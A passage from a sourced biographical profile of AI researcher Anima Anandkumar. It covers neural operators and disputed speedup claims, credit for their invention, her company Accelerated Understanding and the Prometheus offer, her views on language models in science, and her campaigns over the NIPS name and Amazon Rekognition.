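Bacteria can swim up a catheter against the flow and enter the body. In a 2024 study in *Science Advances*, Tingtao Zhou, Xuan Wan, Anandkumar and colleagues, most of them at Caltech, used a neural operator to predict how densely bacteria would gather in the moving fluid. They then used it to choose shapes inside the tube that would keep the bacteria from getting upstream.

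According to Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, the new design reduced bacterial contamination about a hundredfold. *Venous access devices*, a medical review, describes what appears to be the same result as an up to hundredfold reduction in infection rates. That is a stronger claim, since reducing bacteria in a tube doesn't necessarily reduce patient infections by the same factor.

### Are neural operators really that much faster?

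Azizzadenesheli and colleagues claim that neural operators are four to five orders of magnitude faster than existing simulators, and 700,000 times faster for underground carbon dioxide storage. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, argued that such figures often come from unfair comparisons. They looked at 76 papers whose methods were claimed to beat a numerical solver on a fluid-related PDE, and judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

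Their main point is that a solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. A fair test therefore compares speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracies at equal speed. Otherwise, running the same solver on a coarser grid could make it seem orders of magnitude faster. They also require the solver to be efficient for the problem in question.

The FNO paper was the most cited of the 76, and it broke the first rule. Li and colleagues had given the solver the longest time steps it could handle, but they hadn't coarsened its grid to match the FNO's accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison with a different solver on a 7 × 7 grid. The FNO was then 7 times faster instead of up to 1,000 times, and it had the advantage of running on a GPU while the solver ran on a laptop's CPU.

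Two later papers from Anandkumar's group are also among the 60, one on physics-informed neural operators and one on FNOs for irregular shapes. But her group's methods did better than most when McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten papers' comparisons with stronger solvers. The solver outperformed the paper's method in seven of the ten, and the FNO and the physics-informed version were two of the three exceptions.

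The review excluded weather models, so it doesn't directly address the 45,000-fold claim. That comparison would probably break the same rule, since nobody had coarsened the IFS to match FourCastNet's accuracy. But the practical benefit in weather forecasting doesn't depend on the exact speedup. Centers using conventional models have enough computing power for about 50 forecasts per ensemble, and a model that needs much less computation makes 1,000 feasible.

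Other researchers have largely accepted the criticism. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), Brandstetter called the approach promising but agreed that it needs stronger benchmarks. One of Brandstetter's papers had done badly in the reruns. In *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues also complained of weak baselines and proposed a shared set of tests.

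Anandkumar's group had also asked for better benchmarks in its 2023 review, but its objection was that many existing ones use a single resolution and so can't measure the main advantage of neural operators. The group also argued that, regardless of speed, neural operators have the advantage of being able to learn from real observations, while a numerical solver inherits any errors in its equations. McGreivy is more skeptical about AI in physics generally, and wrote about his own disappointing results in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*.

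### Did she invent neural operators?

AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Anima Anandkumar* (2024) calls her the inventor of neural operators, and Caltech has written that she "first introduced" them in 2020. The method was published as joint work, however. Li and colleagues trace it to a paper they posted in March 2020, which has the same seven authors as the FNO paper.

Zongyi Li, then a doctoral student at Caltech, is the first author of both papers, which in machine learning usually means having done the largest share of the work. Anandkumar is listed last, the usual place for a senior researcher. The others are Nikola Kovachki, Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, Burigede Liu, Kaushik Bhattacharya and Andrew Stuart. Bhattacharya, who works on the mechanics of materials, and Stuart, who works on applied mathematics, are professors at Caltech. In 2020, those two and Kovachki also wrote a paper without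 Anandkumar on learning solutions of PDEs with neural networks, which the FNO paper lists as part of the same line of research.

The FNO paper also lists DeepONet, which Lu Lu, Pengzhan Jin and George Karniadakis had posted in October 2019, five months before the first neural operator paper. In DeepONet, one network processes the input function, another processes the location where the user wants an answer, and their outputs are then combined. It drew on a 1995 theorem by Tianping Chen and Hong Chen that neural networks can in principle approximate operators.

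Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that the original DeepONet could only read its input on a fixed grid. They classify later versions that lack this limit as a special case of neural operators. Others treat DeepONet and neural operators as parallel inventions, and *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) credits both groups with the idea of learning a PDE's solution operator. Anandkumar has a good claim to be a co-inventor of neural operators and of the FNO, but her group wasn't the first to train a neural network to map functions to functions.

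### Agents, genomes and awards

At Nvidia, Anandkumar also worked with Linxi "Jim" Fan, Yuke Zhu and others on AI agents, which choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. MineDojo (2022) provides tasks and online data for training agents in the video game Minecraft. Voyager (2023) uses a language model (an AI model trained mainly on text to predict what comes next) to play the game by writing programs and saving those that work. Eureka (2023) uses a language model to write the scoring rule that a robot uses to learn a skill. Anandkumar was also one of many authors of GenSLMs, a set of genome models that won the 2022 Gordon Bell special prize for Covid-19 research. As she explained in her slides *AI + Science* (2023), these models learn to predict the next piece of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The team used them to study how the coronavirus evolves.

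Anandkumar's CV lists two Outstanding Paper Awards from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. MineDojo won in 2022, and ClimSim, a climate-modeling data set with many authors, won in 2023. She became a fellow of the IEEE in 2020 and of the Association for Computing Machinery in 2022. In 2023 she received a Guggenheim Fellowship and became a senior fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences program that funds research on making AI benefit society.

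## What does she do now, and what has she argued in public?

As of December 2026, Anandkumar is a professor at Caltech and a co-founder of Accelerated Understanding, which wants to replace many specialized physics simulators with a single AI model. She founded it with her husband, Benedikt Jenik, an AI infrastructure engineer.

She also sits on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a 15-person group set up in 2023 whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Thomas Südhof. In August 2026, Latent Space still called her appointment recent. In an undated Caltech interview, *Anima Anandkumar Appointed to UN Scientific Advisory Board*, she said she had also joined an AI advisory board for the Estonian government.

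In 2024, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Anandkumar a fellow, IIT Madras gave her its Distinguished Alumnus Award, and she was a finalist for a Blavatnik National Award, a prize for young scientists. Her CV lists the IEEE's Kiyo Tomiyasu Award and a TIME100 Impact Award for 2025. In September 2026, TIME put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, as Kumar reported in *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list* (2026).

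### Turning down Project Prometheus

Most public information about the company's origins comes from Dastin's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, which Reuters published on August 25, 2026. Anandkumar said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, encouraged her to pursue the idea. Huang had presented her work on neural operators at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2021. She recalled that when she suggested AI might outdo theoretical physicists, Huang answered, "I want it to eat all their lunches."

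The company's exact start date is unclear. Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) says it began in early 2024, a few months after she left Nvidia. Dastin says only that she and Jenik had already started it by late 2024. Her March 2026 CV doesn't mention the company, which launched publicly that August.

In late 2024, the couple had dinner near Los Angeles with Vik Bajaj, an investor and biotech entrepreneur who later co-founded Prometheus with Jeff Bezos. Bajaj discussed a collaboration and, later, an offer letter titled "Project Prometheus". According to the copy Reuters saw, Anandkumar could be the company's public face, sit on its board and own its scientific vision, while Jenik would be a board observer. Together they could get a 35% stake and a $1 million annual salary, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter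 outlined more than $2 billion in funding from Bezos and other investors.

They decided to continue on their own, and Dastin doesn't report why. Prometheus, which wants to automate manufacturing of complex physical systems, declined to comment on the offer. It raised $12 billion in June 2026.

### Five trillion pieces of data

Accelerated Understanding says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt in tests. Dastin says this is about 5 million times as much as the flagship language models of Anthropic and Google can typically take in.

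A "piece of data" here seems to be a point on a grid. Anandkumar told Latent Space that an industrial problem with a few hundred grid points in each dimension has a "context length" of hundreds of billions or more. (For a language model, context length is the amount of text it can take in at once.) Her arithmetic works only if time counts as a fourth dimension. A grid with 600 points in each of three dimensions has 216 million points, and adding 600 time steps raises the total to about 130 billion.

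Five trillion points would fill a cube with about 17,100 points along each side. If the data also cover time, the cube would have about 1,500 points along each side for 1,500 time steps. If the company also counts five quantities at each point, such as pressure, temperature and three components of velocity, the cube would have only 1,000 points along each side for 1,000 time steps.

Comparing this with a language model's word count is misleading. Neighboring points in a fluid usually have similar values, so each extra point adds little information, while changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

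A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each piece of its input with every other piece, whereas an FNO uses a fast Fourier transform. For 5 trillion pieces, the transformer would make about 25 trillion trillion comparisons, while the Fourier transform would need roughly 200 trillion operations. This is why Anandkumar says that all the world's computing power wouldn't be enough for a transformer at this scale. However, transformers for images and video usually make fewer comparisons by treating a patch of neighboring points as one piece.

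A more useful comparison would be with numerical solvers, which already run on grids of trillions of points on the largest supercomputers. Dastin reports no figures for the model's accuracy or speed. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, the kind McGreivy and Hakim recommended, customers can learn from the 5 trillion figure how large a problem the model can accept, but not how well it can solve it.

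The founders generate the model's training data with numerical solvers and start with simple equations at low resolution, according to *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, Summify's machine-written summary of a podcast with both of them. They also train the model to obey the physical equations, as with the physics-informed neural operator. This produces an error signal throughout the simulated region, rather than the single score a chatbot gets when a person rates its answer.

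Their main bet is that learning one kind of physics helps a model with others. In *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), an interview in IIT Madras's science magazine, Shaastra, Anandkumar said her group had trained one model on several phenomena, including fluid flow and heat transfer, and that it did better than narrower models. That model was about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to Summify, the founders say the advantage still holds for their much larger model, but the summary gives no measurements.

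The company is starting with business customers, particularly in semiconductors and energy. Anandkumar told Business Standard in October 2026 that it was already working on new designs with chip makers, but she declined to name them. She also declined to discuss funding with Reuters or to name the computing providers that had supplied hardware. Nvidia didn't answer when Reuters asked whether it was a backer.

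### Why she thinks language models aren't enough

Anandkumar has argued since at least 2024 that language models don't understand the physical world. In her TED talk that year, summarized in TEDxTallinn's *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, she said that they may help generate ideas but can't do the hard part of science, which is simulating the physics. She told Shaastra that August that a chatbot can look up tomorrow's weather but can't work it out internally. She also said that it can suggest interesting shapes for an aircraft wing, but that most of them won't fly.

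She makes the argument in most detail in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), an essay for *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She writes that science has plenty of ideas, but the time and cost of testing them hold it back. An AI that only produces more ideas, she argues, makes the good ones harder to find.

For example, suppose a lab can run 50 experiments a year and one idea in 100 works. It will average one success every two years, whether an AI gives it 1,000 ideas or a million. Now suppose a simulator can reject 90% of the bad ideas without losing any good ones. About one in 11 of the remaining ideas will work, so the lab can expect between four and five successes a year.

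Anandkumar's example of an oversized haystack is the 2.2 million new crystal structures that Google DeepMind's AI system GNoME discovered. In later experiments, many of the materials didn't work as predicted. GNoME wasn't a language model, so the example is evidence about AI trained only on data, which the essay also criticizes.

One objection is that a language model can write a program that runs a numerical solver, then use the result to improve its idea, without simulating the physics itself. But solvers are often too slow to test thousands of designs, and a fast neural operator could replace them. Her argument is therefore stronger as a case for giving language models better simulators than as a case against using language models. She accepts that they can be part of the process, and she now has a commercial interest in the simulators.

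### Accuracy and honest confidence

Anandkumar stressed at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in India on November 12, 2026, that AI for science has to be accurate as well as fast, as Hindustan Times reported in *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI’s story in science* (2026). Part of the reason, she had told Shaastra in 2024, is that even very small eddies can greatly affect where a hurricane goes, so a model that blurs the fine detail can get the storm's path wrong.

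Anandkumar has often emphasized speed when presenting her work. Her February 2024 slides for the US National AI Advisory Committee describe her group's AI as 45,000 times faster than current weather models, but don't mention the differences in hardware and resolution. The *Dædalus* essay still describes neural operators as four to six orders of magnitude faster than numerical solvers, although McGreivy and Hakim published their criticism of such figures in 2024.

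In the essay, Anandkumar cautions that AI trained only on data is typically overconfident when given inputs unlike its training examples. A well-calibrated model's probabilities match how often events happen, so if it forecasts a 30% chance of flooding on 100 different days, floods should follow on about 30 of them. She writes that her team trained FourCastNet 3 on sets of forecasts so that it would estimate the chances of extreme weather properly.

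She also warns that a few successful hurricane forecasts don't prove that AI is better at predicting extreme weather. She notes that some AI weather models can't forecast "gray swans", events so rare that the training data contain no examples. She cites a study in which Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all hurricanes of Category 3 and above from the training data of an earlier version of FourCastNet. The model could then no longer forecast Category 5 storms.

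As a remedy, she proposes building the laws of physics into the model, which makes it possible to reject some wrong answers without an experiment. This works best where scientists already know the equations, but there is no equation for whether a drug is safe, for example.

### Autonomous AI scientists and mathematics

Anandkumar also discussed an "autonomous AI scientist" at the November summit. Hindustan Times' *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026) describes her talk as a corrective to the industry's obsession with chatbots and autonomous agents. She said the breakthroughs that matter in the next few years would come from scientific discoveries, with AI connecting several disciplines, according to Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026).

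Her *Dædalus* essay had already discussed "AI scientists", systems that use language models to propose hypotheses. She credits them with some success in specific cases, such as finding new uses for existing drugs. But she thinks systems that learn only from text are unlikely to identify which of their ideas will work in the physical world.

Her haystack argument doesn't apply to mathematics in the same way, because formal proofs are easy to check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies every step, so a model can try many ideas and quickly discard the wrong ones. Anandkumar led the team that in 2023 released LeanDojo, an open-source tool that connects language models to Lean. She argues that automatic checking is essential for long proofs because errors otherwise build up.

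The essay appeared in early 2026, and its main evidence of progress was AI's gold-medal performance in a contest for high school students. It also discussed the Navier–Stokes problem, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Anandkumar observed that neural networks had helped with the numerical work while humans had so far done the symbolic reasoning, and she asked whether AI could do both.

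She has since worked on using Lean to check neural networks. Latent Space describes TorchLean, her group's framework for writing a network in Lean and proving limits on its behavior. Such a proof could matter if a neural network were helping to control a fusion reactor.

### Regulation and extinction risk

Anandkumar has spoken about AI regulation, but she doesn't seem to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction. She came closest in Caltech's interview about the UN board, where she said that there was "a lot of fearmongering" about AI and that some of it was almost science fiction. She didn't say which fears she meant, so it's unclear from the remark how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Bengio, her colleague on the board, has repeatedly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

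In the same interview, she said that regulation should be based on science, shouldn't benefit only big companies, and shouldn't hinder open-source development. Her team's open release of FourCastNet helps explain the last point. She said that weather agencies in many countries had since adopted AI models. In India, such models help predict the monsoon, which determines when many farmers plant.

She also wants countries to have AI that understands their own languages and cultures. She told Caltech that language models could help educate people who don't speak English, if developers trained good models in local languages.

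### The NIPS name, face recognition and bias

In 2018, Anandkumar was one of the most visible campaigners for renaming the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then called NIPS. Critics said the acronym resembled a slur for Japanese people and invited sexual jokes, which had appeared on T-shirts and in the name of an unofficial event. They thought the name made the conference less welcoming to women, who were already a small minority there.

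The conference's board surveyed past attendees and announced in October 2018 that it would keep the acronym NIPS, since there was no consensus for a change and no popular alternative. Other opponents of a change argued that the acronym was decades old and not meant to offend, or that a new one would do little about the real obstacles women faced. Anandkumar started a petition and promoted the hashtag #ProtestNIPS. More than a thousand people signed the petition, and in November the board changed the acronym to NeurIPS but kept the full name.

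The following year, she opposed Rekognition, a service for analyzing faces sold by her former employer, Amazon. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had tested it and found that it got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time but made no such errors for lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing gender is different from matching a face to an identity, which is what police use the service for.

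In April 2019, Anandkumar and other AI researchers signed an open letter defending the study and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They argued that no law or required standard ensured that police would use it without violating civil liberties. Amazon suspended police use of the service in June 2020.

Her later comments on bias are less absolute. She told Shaastra in 2024 that developers can't remove every bias during a language model's initial training, and that some differences in treatment are useful. For example, medical advice may need to vary between groups, but stereotypes in hiring do harm. She therefore suggested adjusting the model after that training to suit its intended use. Her group released BiasTestGPT, a tool that lets users choose which social groups and language models to test.
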